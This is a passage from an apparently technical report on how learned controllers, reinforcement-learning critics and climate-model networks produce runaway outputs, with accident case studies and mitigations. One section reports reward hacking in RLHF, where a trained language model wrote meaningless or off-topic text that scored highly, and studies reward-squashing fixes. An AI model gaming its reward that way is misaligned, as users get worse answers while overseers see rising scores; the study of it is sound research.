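The invented controller is badly wrong outside its training range, but a runaway can also begin with much smaller errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies policies that choose continuous actions, such as forces, and learn only from an expert's demonstrations, without knowing how the system behaves. It proves that in some tasks, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both on its own and under the expert's control.

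The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart. A policy that did nothing would leave both systems stable but would imitate both experts poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states therefore destabilizes at least one of the systems, where small errors then grow.

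Simchowitz and colleagues also ran several policies on a difficult system built for the proof. Random commands and zero commands caused larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but these errors did not accumulate, and in the end both did better than every learned policy. Learned policies that carried out four or eight actions at a time without new measurements did better than those that chose one action at a time. A likely reason is that the stable system damps errors while the loop is open.

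These are worst-case results, and they depend on the data. Simple imitation avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Without that spread, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth when the system may be unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, executing actions in sequences and collecting more varied data.

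### What a limit can cost

The clipped controller succeeded partly because its system returns to zero by itself. Now consider

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

Without correction, the deviation grows by 20% per step. When x is positive, the strongest correction is u = −1, which gives x′ = 1.2x − 1. At x = 5, this correction keeps the state at 5. From x = 6, it gives 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73 over the next three steps. No controller, learned or otherwise, can bring the state back once it is above 5 or below −5.

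A tighter limit makes the recoverable range smaller. If software clips the command to ±0.4, as in the first example, the boundary moves from 5 to 2, and a state starting at x = 3 grows to 3.2, 3.44 and 3.73. Clipping helped the learned controller in the first example, but the same controller would do better here without it. At x = 3 its command is −5.4, which drives the actuator to its physical limit of −1, and the state falls to 2.6, 2.12, 1.54 and 0.85.

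Stein (2003) shows that in any linear system with an unstable direction, a large enough deviation along that direction will keep growing despite the strongest allowed correction. Engineers sometimes accept this risk for better performance. Stein describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, whose designers made it unstable for aerodynamic efficiency. At low speeds its deviations grew so quickly that flying it without automatic control would have been like balancing a one-foot stick on a hand.

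### Actuator saturation

Every real actuator limits the command it receives. *Integrator Anti-windup*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives the examples of a motor that accepts 0 to 3 volts and a car that steers at most 30 degrees either way. An actuator saturates when it reaches its limit. If the robot arm's motor driver accepts at most 12 volts, a command of 6,550 volts has the same effect as a command of 12 volts.

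This prevents unlimited commands, but it does not necessarily stop a runaway. Suppose the actuator in the first example can deliver commands between −10 and 10. From x = 4, the system still goes to −4.3, 4.78 and −5.55, and then the actuator saturates. The deviation stops growing, but the system never recovers. It ends up swinging between about 5.3 and −5.3, with the actuator jumping from one limit to the other at every step. The system would recover from every starting point only if the actuator's limit were below 6.65. A hardware limit is set by what the actuator can deliver, which may be much more than the rest of the system can safely take.

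Saturation also weakens the feedback. While the actuator is at its limit, changes in the command have no effect unless they bring the command back within range. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) therefore describes a persistently saturated controller as running in open loop.

### Integrator windup

A controller with memory can cause trouble even after the original disturbance has ended. A PID controller adds three terms, which depend on the present error, a running sum of past errors (the integral, or "I", term) and the error's rate of change. Åström and Murray show that the sum is useful because it keeps changing, and so does the command, as long as any error remains. The system can therefore settle only when the error is zero.

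If the actuator saturates, the error may persist however large the command becomes. The controller's running sum of the error then keeps growing, which is called integrator windup. For example, a car on a steep hill may stay 5 km/h below its cruise-control setting for 60 seconds, even at full throttle, which adds 300 to the sum. After the hill, it takes 30 seconds at 10 km/h too fast to bring the sum back to its earlier value. Until then, the controller commands more throttle than the current speed justifies.

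A learned model above a PID controller could start the same process by setting an impossible target. The PID controller would saturate, and its integral would grow for as long as the target remained. The controller could then keep pushing in the wrong direction even after the model's output had returned to normal. A common remedy is to feed the difference between the requested and delivered commands back into the integral to stop it growing. According to the University of Illinois slides, this kind of correction prevents overshoot and oscillation but cannot make a limited actuator respond faster.

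*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) explains that slow or unstable systems can behave in a way similar to windup even when the controller has no integral. In both cases, the controller's internal state doesn't match what the actuator has done. A learned policy with memory could have the same problem if it received no information about the commands that the actuator failed to carry out.

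### Rate limits

Actuators also have a maximum speed. Suppose the system is again the unstable x′ = 1.2x + u, but u can now have any size and can change by at most 0.3 per step. If the actuator could keep up, the controller u = −0.7x would halve the deviation at every step. With u starting at zero, the system recovers from x = 3 after overshooting to about −1.4. From x = 4, u reaches −2.1 and cannot reverse in time. It is still negative when x passes zero, so it keeps pushing x downward, and after 15 steps x is about −10.

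The controller's formula is correct, and whether the controller fails depends only on the size of the deviation. Stein found the same pattern in simulations of an X-29 controller with rate-limited actuators. The controller handled small pilot commands normally. Larger commands drove the actuators to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge.

Rate limits have contributed to accidents. The JAS-39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable by design, crashed on landing in 1989. Stein reports that investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations involving actuator saturation. Engineers redesigned the control software, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Stein also points to the Chernobyl disaster, where the automatic controller responded to rising power by inserting the available control rods at full speed. The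 response was in the right direction, but it was too weak and too slow.

Making the controller respond less strongly can reduce the danger. Sarhadi quotes a 1961 NASA report on the F-104A, a jet whose automatic yaw damper (a system that suppresses side-to-side swings) became completely ineffective because it responded so strongly that its actuator reached both its position and speed limits. The motions became much smaller after engineers weakened the response and doubled the actuator's speed. In Sarhadi's own simulations of an underwater vehicle, the rudder could turn at most 20 degrees either way and move at 30 degrees per second. Three types of controller all became unstable during demanding course changes when they did not account for these limits, while versions that did account for them followed the course. A steep extrapolation in a learned controller has the same effect as an overly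 strong response, but only when the deviation is already large.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Two accidents show what a wrong value can do even when every actuator stays within its physical limits. Both involved conventionally written software, not learned systems, so they are evidence of what happens after an extreme value enters a control system, but not of how often learned models produce one.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a unit that measured the rocket's motion and orientation. Its software, mostly reused from Ariane 4, converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight, so the number became too large to convert.

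The failed calculation was useful only before lift-off, but the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any software error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated this pattern as flight data and responded by turning the nozzles of the boosters and main engine as far as they would go. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and aerodynamic forces tore the boosters away, which triggered the rocket's self-destruct system.

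The full-deflection command was within the hardware's range, but the rocket could not withstand it at that speed. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or large safety margins would keep the values in range. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief.

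Testing missed the problem because no test subjected the real measuring unit to Ariane 5's expected trajectory. Engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the flight, but replaced the two units with software models. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. The Board also considered it a mistake for the units to shut down after detecting an out-of-range value, since they could have continued to supply their best estimates.

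### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that one of three sensor units had sent the flight control computers brief false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings can lose lift, so the computers automatically push the nose down.

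The true angle was about 2 degrees, but the false spikes were 50.6 degrees. To guard against bad readings, the computers normally averaged two sensors and limited how fast the average could change. If one reading differed too much from the others, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted one new average without the rate limit or the usual comparison. A second spike was present at that moment, so the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and accepted a value of about 26.

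A simple range check did not help, because the average angle of 26 degrees was within its limits. According to the ATSB report, an angle outside −10 to +30 degrees would have switched off one of the two automatic protections that pushed the nose down. Instead, both remained active. One could move the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) by 4 degrees and the other by 6, and together they commanded 10 of the 15 degrees that the elevators could physically move in that direction.

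The command lasted less than two seconds, and for most of that time the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The downward acceleration peaked at 0.8 g near the aircraft's centre of gravity, within the normal operating range in the maintenance manual. It still threw nearly everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

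Limits on the size and use of the command reduced the danger. The design prevented either protection from responding to such spikes close to the ground, where a dive would have been most dangerous. The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus later redesigned the software.

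## Why do value and reward estimates run away during reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learner computes its training targets from its own earlier estimates, which can create a feedback loop. If the estimates are too high, training can push them even higher.

### Targets built from estimates

Many reinforcement learners choose actions by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards counting slightly less. The network that estimates Q-values, called the critic, has no table of right answers to learn from, because the future rewards are unknown when the action is taken. The standard method, Q-learning, builds a target from the reward r that followed the action and the critic's own estimate at the next state s′:

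target = r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A critic that returns a million must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right value.

Value estimates can run away because the training target uses the maximum Q-value over all possible actions, including actions missing from the data. Suppose a robot can push with any force between −1 and 1, but its stored data contain only forces between −0.2 and 0.2. At the next state, the Q-value rises from 9 to 11 over that range. A ReLU network tends to continue the line, which gives 15 at a force of 1. The true value there might be 2, because the robot would fall over. The maximum is still 15, so with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 15.85. The best action in the data would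 have given 11.89. Training on the inflated target raises the estimate for the earlier state, which is then used in the targets for the states before it.

Random errors have the same effect, because the maximum tends to fall on actions the critic happens to overrate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learning from stored data adds another problem, since the selected action may never occur in the data. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the resulting uncertainty in the target grows at least with the square of the distance between the policy's action and the stored one, provided the critic's output changes with the action.

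A robot that can practise will eventually try the hard push, fall over and record a low reward, which corrects the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction because it learns only from a fixed set of past experience, so an overrated action can stay overrated throughout training. People usually use it because practice would be dangerous or expensive.

### How an error feeds itself

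Overestimated values may settle at a level that is too high rather than growing without limit. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain when the estimates keep growing. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at another.

Value estimates can run away even in a critic with a single weight. Let Q = w·a, where the action a can be anything from 0 to 2, and let the data contain one action, a = 1, with a reward of 0. The same formula gives the Q-values in the next state, and all true Q-values are 0. If w starts at 0.01, the prediction for the stored action is 0.01. The target uses the action with the highest predicted value, a = 2, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step raises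 w to 0.01098. This raises the target almost twice as much as the prediction, so the gap between them grows. Every step multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 steps w is about 115.

With many stored transitions, the errors form a list u, in which each entry is a prediction minus its target. Let X stand for the stored state-action pairs, and X* for the next states paired with the actions that the critic rates highest there. A training step with learning rate η changes the predictions at X by −ηG(X, X)u, where G is the table of kernel values. It also changes the predictions at X* by −ηG(X*, X)u, and the targets move by γ times that amount. Subtracting the change in the targets from the change in the predictions gives

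new u = (I + ηA)u, with A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves u unchanged. In the one-weight critic, G(X, X) is 1 and G(X*, X) is 2, so A = 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. If the largest possible action were 1, A would be −0.01 and the error would slowly shrink.

When A is a matrix, the errors diverge if any of its eigenvalues has a positive real part. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors that A only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, so each training step multiplies the pattern by 1 + ηλ. A positive real part means that, for some pattern of errors, training moves the targets away faster than the predictions can follow.

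This result assumes very small training steps. It also assumes that, after some point in training, the highest-rated actions stop changing and the kernel keeps the same proportions. Yue and colleagues observed both in simulated robot tasks but could not fully explain why. The highest-rated actions settled at the edge of the permitted range, where a ReLU network that continues a rising trend gives its largest values.

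### A collapse predicted 105 steps ahead

In the one-weight critic, the error grows by the same factor at each step. Under ordinary gradient descent, a deeper network diverges faster because its kernel grows with its weights. When Yue and colleagues multiplied all the weights of a diverging three-layer network by 5, the output grew by a factor of 124.99 and the kernel by a factor of 624.99, close to the 125 (5³) and 625 (5⁴) that their theory gives. Larger errors therefore lead to larger weights, which make the errors grow by a larger factor at the next step. The theory predicts that the error becomes infinite after a finite number of steps. In a two-layer network, the reciprocal of the error's size should fall linearly to zero.

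The researchers tested this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane in eight possible directions. All rewards were zero, so every true Q-value was zero too. They trained a two-layer critic with 200 hidden units on 100 random state-action pairs. Using only steps 450 to 500, they fitted the line

1/(size of u) ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144 × step,

which reaches zero at about step 605. They continued training, and at that step the network's weights and outputs stopped being valid numbers. The approach to the collapse is deceptively mild. According to the line, the size of the error is about 7 at step 500 and 70 at step 595, and it is still only about 700 one step before the end.

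Most practitioners use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a huge gradient moves a weight by only about the learning rate. Once divergence begins, the weights grow in proportion to the number of steps. A network with L layers multiplies L sets of weights together, so its Q-values grow like the Lth power of the number of steps. In simulated robot tasks, three-layer critics trained with Adam showed the predicted cubic growth, with Q-values rising about eightfold when the number of steps doubled. This slower growth leaves more time to notice the divergence, but it does not stop by itself.

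The eigenvalue also predicted whether a run would diverge. When Yue and colleagues varied the discount factor, the runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. On other tasks, the eigenvalue rose with the Q-values, with exceptions such as a maze task where the Q-values rose while the plain eigenvalue stayed low. In that task, only a version computed from a normalized kernel revealed the problem.

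The theory leaves out a common safeguard, in which a slowly updated copy of the critic computes the targets. This delays the feedback, and it helped prevent divergence in the researchers' experiments. The theory also does not cover learners that keep collecting new data.

### What layer normalization changed

The eigenvalue becomes positive when training on stored actions has too much influence on distant ones. In a two-layer ReLU network that Yue and colleagues examined, a training step at the input (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the output at the training input. After they added layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values for each input, the training step changed the output most at the training input and less at inputs farther away.

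They then tested normalization on nine datasets of simulated walking and running, keeping only a random 1% of the stored transitions. On each dataset, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. With so little data, the Q-values of all the standard algorithms diverged, and their total scores over the nine datasets were about 50 to 150. Layer normalization in the critic raised the total from 50 to 300 for CQL, which lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. The total for TD3+BC, which penalizes departures from the stored actions, rose from 70 to 228. Even 300 averages only 33 per dataset. With all the data, normalization made little difference.

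A second experiment shows why keeping the policy close to the stored actions is not always enough. A simulated four-legged robot had to get through a large maze, using data with many poor attempts. With a weak penalty for departing from the data, the robot did fairly well at first, but then the Q-values diverged and the score fell to zero. With a strong penalty, it copied the poor attempts too closely and never got out. Adding layer normalization to the weak-penalty version kept both the Q-values and the score stable. Over six maze datasets, layer normalization raised the average score from 29.6 to 73.1, and also training more often on successful attempts raised it to 80.8.

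The choice of which layers to normalize also mattered. In one large maze, normalizing only the first of three hidden layers gave a score of 0, normalizing only the last gave 17.8, and normalizing all three gave 72.7. In another large maze, normalizing only the first layer gave 60.2. Each of these arrangements limits the critic's output as long as the weights stay fixed, so having a limit cannot explain the differences in score.

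### The limit on a normalized critic

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give a more direct argument for layer normalization. They trained a standard algorithm on equal shares of stored and new experience. On complex tasks its Q-values diverged, and layer normalization in the critic stopped this. Their explanation starts from the critic's last step, which multiplies the normalized values ψ, after a ReLU, by a list of weights w. The length of a list of numbers, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Since ReLU cannot make a list longer, and a product of two lists is at most the product of their lengths,

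|Q| = |w · ReLU(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖w‖.

The argument holds for every state and action, including those absent from the data. The last inequality, however, assumes that ψ has a length of at most 1. Layer normalization gives the n values in ψ a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so their squares add up to n and their length is √n. The correct limit is therefore

|Q| ≤ √n · ‖w‖.

With 256 values, this is 16 times the published limit. The output can come close to this higher limit, because a list with one large positive value and 255 small negative ones keeps nearly all its length after the ReLU. Many implementations also multiply the normalized values by learned scales and add learned shifts, which change the limit.

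The missing factor does not change the main conclusion that the output has a finite limit for given weights. But that limit changes as training changes the weights. Under Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003, each of 256 last-layer weights can move by about 0.0003 per step. If they all moved away from zero at that rate, the limit, √n · ‖w‖, would grow by about 0.077 per step, or 77,000 over a million steps. The bound therefore cannot rule out divergence during training. The kernel argument of Yue and colleagues addresses divergence more directly, by explaining why updates to a normalized critic have less tendency to raise its own targets.

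Ball and colleagues also infer that unfamiliar actions are unlikely to receive much higher Q-values than those already seen in the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the stored actions in four datasets with the actions that the critic rated highest. The stored actions averaged between 62% and 84% of the largest possible size, depending on the dataset. The highest-rated actions averaged between 95% and 99% without layer normalization, and between 94% and 99% with it. If Q-values keep rising even slightly toward the edge of the action range, the highest-rated action will be at the edge, however low the bound on Q-values is.

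The remedy in that paper, called PARS, makes Q-values decrease outside the range of the data. It multiplies all rewards by a large constant, which in a normalized network reduces the influence of stored actions on distant ones. It also trains the critic to return the lowest possible Q-value for impossible actions, which lie 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. PARS averaged 81.6 on eight maze datasets, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods. Decreasing predictions can be less accurate, as in the paper's toy example, where the true function keeps rising outside the data, but they keep the learner away from actions it has no data on.

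### Critics with a fixed range

Many recent critics keep their Q-values within limits that do not depend on the network's weights. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns (total discounted rewards). The Q-value is the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities. If the list runs from −5 to 5, the Q-value must stay in that range, whatever the network's weights and input. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such categorical critics as widely adopted.

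Lee and colleagues also rescale the network's weights to length 1 after every training step, and its internal values to length 1 for each input. With features of length 1, the limit that Ball and colleagues published would hold without an added factor of √n. On two groups of difficult tasks, the sizes of the network's weights and gradients stayed stable during training, while those of an earlier design with layer normalization fluctuated.

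A fixed range is useful only if the true returns fit inside it. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the rewards by a number that depends on the largest return so far. If that return is 500 and the range ends at 5, they divide by at least 100. *Momba* (2026) also scales by the largest observed return. *XQC* (2025) divides by the standard deviation of the returns, which brings typical returns into the range but could leave a rare, very large one outside.

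*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) explains that a range that is too narrow cuts off real returns, while one that is too wide makes the estimates coarse. For example, 101 evenly spaced returns are 0.1 apart between −5 and 5, but 10 apart between −500 and 500. The researchers let the critic learn the ends of the range during training, with a penalty for making it too wide. This matched a fixed range on most tasks and did better on several, particularly those with simulated humanoids, but it also allows the limit to move again.

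*XQC* also uses batch normalization, which rescales values using averages over many inputs. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, batch normalization made Q-values oscillate. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) offers a possible explanation for these mixed results. When its critic evaluated the current policy's actions, learning was stable if the critic normalized with stored long-run averages, but the Q-values became much less accurate if it used the current batch's averages.

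None of these limits stops a critic from giving an unfamiliar action the highest value in the range, so offline methods still treat such actions separately. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a generative model to detect actions unlike the data, and suppresses only those it classes as harmful. In a test on 10,000 states, the actions it classed as beneficial had higher Q-values than the rest. This is weak evidence that the actions were good, because the Q-values came from the learned critic, whose estimates for unfamiliar actions are in doubt.

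### Reward models and text they never saw

A related problem occurs when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model, which gives any text a single score, on pairs of responses labeled by which is better. They then train the language model, now the policy, to write responses that score highly. The reward model usually stays fixed during this stage, so its errors cannot grow through its own training as a critic's can. But the policy changes until it produces text that the reward model overrates, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning selects overrated actions. Researchers call it reward hacking when scores rise this way but the responses do not improve.

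*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a small language model, Gemma2-2B. When asked to help with a presentation on chips in aerospace, the trained model produced a meaningless mixture of technical and cosmic terms. It also praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length when asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, but gave no comparison.

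*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) attributes such failures to poor generalization by the reward model. It divides most existing remedies into those that make the reward model more robust and those that limit how much the policy can change. Such limits can help a great deal but may also prevent useful improvements.

### Squashing the reward score

Fu and colleagues tested whether limiting the score itself would help. Their method, PAR, takes a response's score and subtracts the score of a reference response, written by the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. It then applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88 and a lead of 10 points gives 0.99995, so the policy gains little reward from extreme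 scores.

They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a common algorithm that uses a critic. The reward model agreed with the labels on about 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the data, they used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for response length. DeepSeek-V3 also graded answers from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

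| Reward used in training | Limit on the reward | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.10% | 1.93 |
| Score standardized by running mean and standard deviation | None | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Upper and lower, both moving | 0.00% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper only | 47.56% | 4.82 |
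| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 66.98% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.81% | 5.06 |

The starting model had an MT-Bench score of 4.56, so training on the raw score made it much worse. Clipping did no better, probably because its limits follow the running mean. As the policy finds higher-scoring text, the mean and the limits rise, so even higher scores are still rewarded. PAR instead measures every score against the unchanged starting model. A fixed ceiling on the raw score, such as 5, also reduced reward hacking, as did a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

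PAR's advantage grew with longer training. During a second pass through the data, its win rate stayed high, while the win rate of the method using the running minimum and maximum fell.

The researchers repeated the comparison between PAR and the raw score on a second dataset with four language models. With PPO and the raw score, the larger Gemma2-9B began reward hacking after about 1,500 steps, and by about step 2,600 its score was collapsing and its win rate fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed with the raw score, but both models remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward and benefited little from PAR. GPT-5-nano judged the responses in these tests. Two of the researchers checked its judgments by rating 200 responses from a PAR-trained model, and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

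PAR seems to work partly by limiting how much the rewards vary, which helps the critic because it has to predict them and learns poorly when they vary too much. The formal guarantee behind this explanation is loose, since it limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², which is one million at the discount factor of 0.999 used in the first experiments. Better evidence comes from GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, where PAR made less difference. With GRPO, the win rate of Llama3.1-8B fell from about 68% to 52% using the raw score, and declined only to about 62% using PAR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better, with a final win rate of 84% against 81% with PAR.

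Reward hacking can occur without extreme scores. In one run of Gemma2-2B with another critic-based algorithm, the average score rose only from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the responses were getting worse. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid of the lead over the reference predicted the judge's preferences well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, but less well above that. The reward model therefore became unreliable long before its scores were extreme. PAR weakens the incentive to increase the lead further but does not remove it. It did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly helped by keeping the policy near its best for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training before the responses get worse.

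## How often do extreme outputs occur in practice?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs on purpose. These tests show that extreme outputs can occur, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, researchers need to count both failures and uses, and to distinguish failures caused by extrapolation from those with other causes, such as software bugs or small errors that add up over time.

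Simulations come closest to supplying all three. The computer makes a known number of predictions and can record every one, and a bad enough value crashes the run. The best counts come from climate models with a learned component and from simulations of atoms moving under learned forces, both of which run in a closed loop.

### Ten years of simulated climate

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how they change in short time steps. Many cloud processes are too small for the cells to represent, so conventional models approximate their effects with formulas. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, replaced one set of these formulas with a neural network in the climate model ICON. For each cell, the network received the temperature, the pressure and the amounts of six forms of water, from vapour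 to snow. It returned rates of change for the temperature and the six amounts. Its training data covered only 12 days in January, from a simulation with a much finer grid, so a ten-year run would include seasons missing from that data.

Without limits on the network's outputs, the simulations crashed within days. Some predictions removed more water than a cell contained, and the resulting negative amounts disrupted the rest of the calculation. The researchers had removed all such cases from the training data, and the negative values were small and rare, but there were still enough to cause a crash. When the researchers set negative amounts to zero, the simulations ran for several years. When they also limited each predicted change to the range seen in training for similar atmospheric states, the simulation lasted the full ten years.

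The two limits typically acted at fewer than 0.1% of grid points in a time step. This count comes from a working closed loop, but it is not a rate of extreme outputs. Some of the corrections were probably tiny, because a cell with almost no rain goes negative if the network predicts even slightly too much evaporation. A limit on size alone would not have prevented this. The network's layer normalization already gave its outputs a finite limit, but even a small output can empty a nearly dry cell. A rate of 0.1% can still mean many corrections, since on a grid with a million points it would be 1,000 per step.

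Sarauer and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and the size of the network. They scored each version on stored data with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, and then measured how long the climate model ran with that version.

| Training samples | Adjustable weights | R² on stored data | Time before crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.69 | 4 months |
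| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.74 | At least 10 years |
| 30 million | 340,248 | 0.75 | At least 10 years |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 23,248 | 0.70 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.71 | 2 years |
| 20 million | 1,345,560 | 0.74 | At least 10 years |

As the number of samples rose from 200,000 to 20 million, the running time grew by a factor of more than 700, while R² rose only from 0.67 to 0.74. Versions with a higher R² ran longer, with one exception, a small network with a score of 0.71 that outlasted a larger one with 0.72. But nobody could have guessed from a difference of 0.07 that one version would fail in a week and the other would run for a decade. R² depends on errors across millions of mostly ordinary cells, so a few dangerous predictions barely change it. The table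 gives only one duration for each version, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

More data probably helped by covering rarer states of the atmosphere, which would make extrapolation less frequent. Adding extreme examples also helped, but with too many of them, the network predicted extreme changes too often and made the simulation unstable.

Not every crash began with an extreme output. In the run that lasted 1.3 years, the high latitudes slowly became too cold and the tropics too warm, and these errors grew until the simulation failed. Any extreme values at the end resulted from this drift, though someone who looked only at the last few time steps could easily have blamed a single bad prediction.

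The ten-year run was stable but not especially accurate. Its average cloud cover was 68.5%, compared with 63.5% in observations and 64.4% with the conventional formulas.

### Ninety networks in one climate model

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, compared many more networks, using designs inspired by the winners of an online competition with about 700 teams. They trained 90 networks by combining six architectures with five training configurations and training each combination from three different sets of random starting weights, or seeds. Each network took the place of the detailed cloud simulations in a climate model that has 384 columns of air, and made a new prediction for every column every 20 simulated minutes.

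The U-Net and ConvNeXt architectures are convolutional networks. Pure ResLSTM and Encoder-Decoder LSTM pass information step by step up and down the column. Squeezeformer and the Pao Model also use attention, which can relate any height in the column directly to any other. The researchers planned to run each network for five simulated years.

| Configuration | Stable | Drifted or crashed |
|---|---|---|
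| Standard | Five of the six architectures | ConvNeXt drifted |
| Network also learns to predict its own error | All but two runs | One Encoder-Decoder LSTM had large temperature errors; one Pao Model crashed in year four |
| Training also penalizes errors in the differences between neighbouring heights | All but one run | One Pure ResLSTM crashed in year five |
| Inputs scaled in three different ways | Both LSTM architectures | Every U-Net, ConvNeXt and Pao Model drifted badly or crashed; one Squeezeformer crashed within 100 days |
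| Extra inputs, such as recent changes and latitude | U-Net and ConvNeXt | Squeezeformer crashed within ten days; two of three Pao Models failed; results from the LSTM architectures varied more between seeds |

Roughly 20 of the 90 runs therefore drifted badly or crashed. The failure rate per prediction is far lower. A network that crashes halfway through the last year of a five-year run has already made about 45 million predictions, one for each of 384 columns at almost 120,000 time steps. If a single bad prediction caused the crash, a failure rate of about one in 45 million was enough to end the run.

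Some crashes had causes other than extrapolation, however. With the extra inputs, 10 of the 18 runs stopped in the fifth year because the computer ran out of memory. Lin and colleagues found that their own software was not releasing memory it no longer needed, so they judged that configuration on four years. Counting every run that ended early would have wrongly included these crashes as network failures.

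Drift can also begin on familiar inputs. On stored data, all 90 networks made similar systematic errors. In the tropics, for example, they added too much moisture near the surface and too little higher up. Once such errors have carried the simulation outside the training data, extrapolation may increase the drift.

Some networks crashed while others with the same architecture, configuration and training data did not. A failure count for one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to how often the next one will fail, even if the developers change only the random starting weights.

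Scores on stored data were again misleading. Squeezeformer scored best of the six architectures, and the extra inputs improved all six scores, but Squeezeformer with the extra inputs crashed within ten simulated days. Lin and colleagues suggest that attention may pick up relationships between distant heights that do not hold once the network runs inside the simulation, but they have not tested this.

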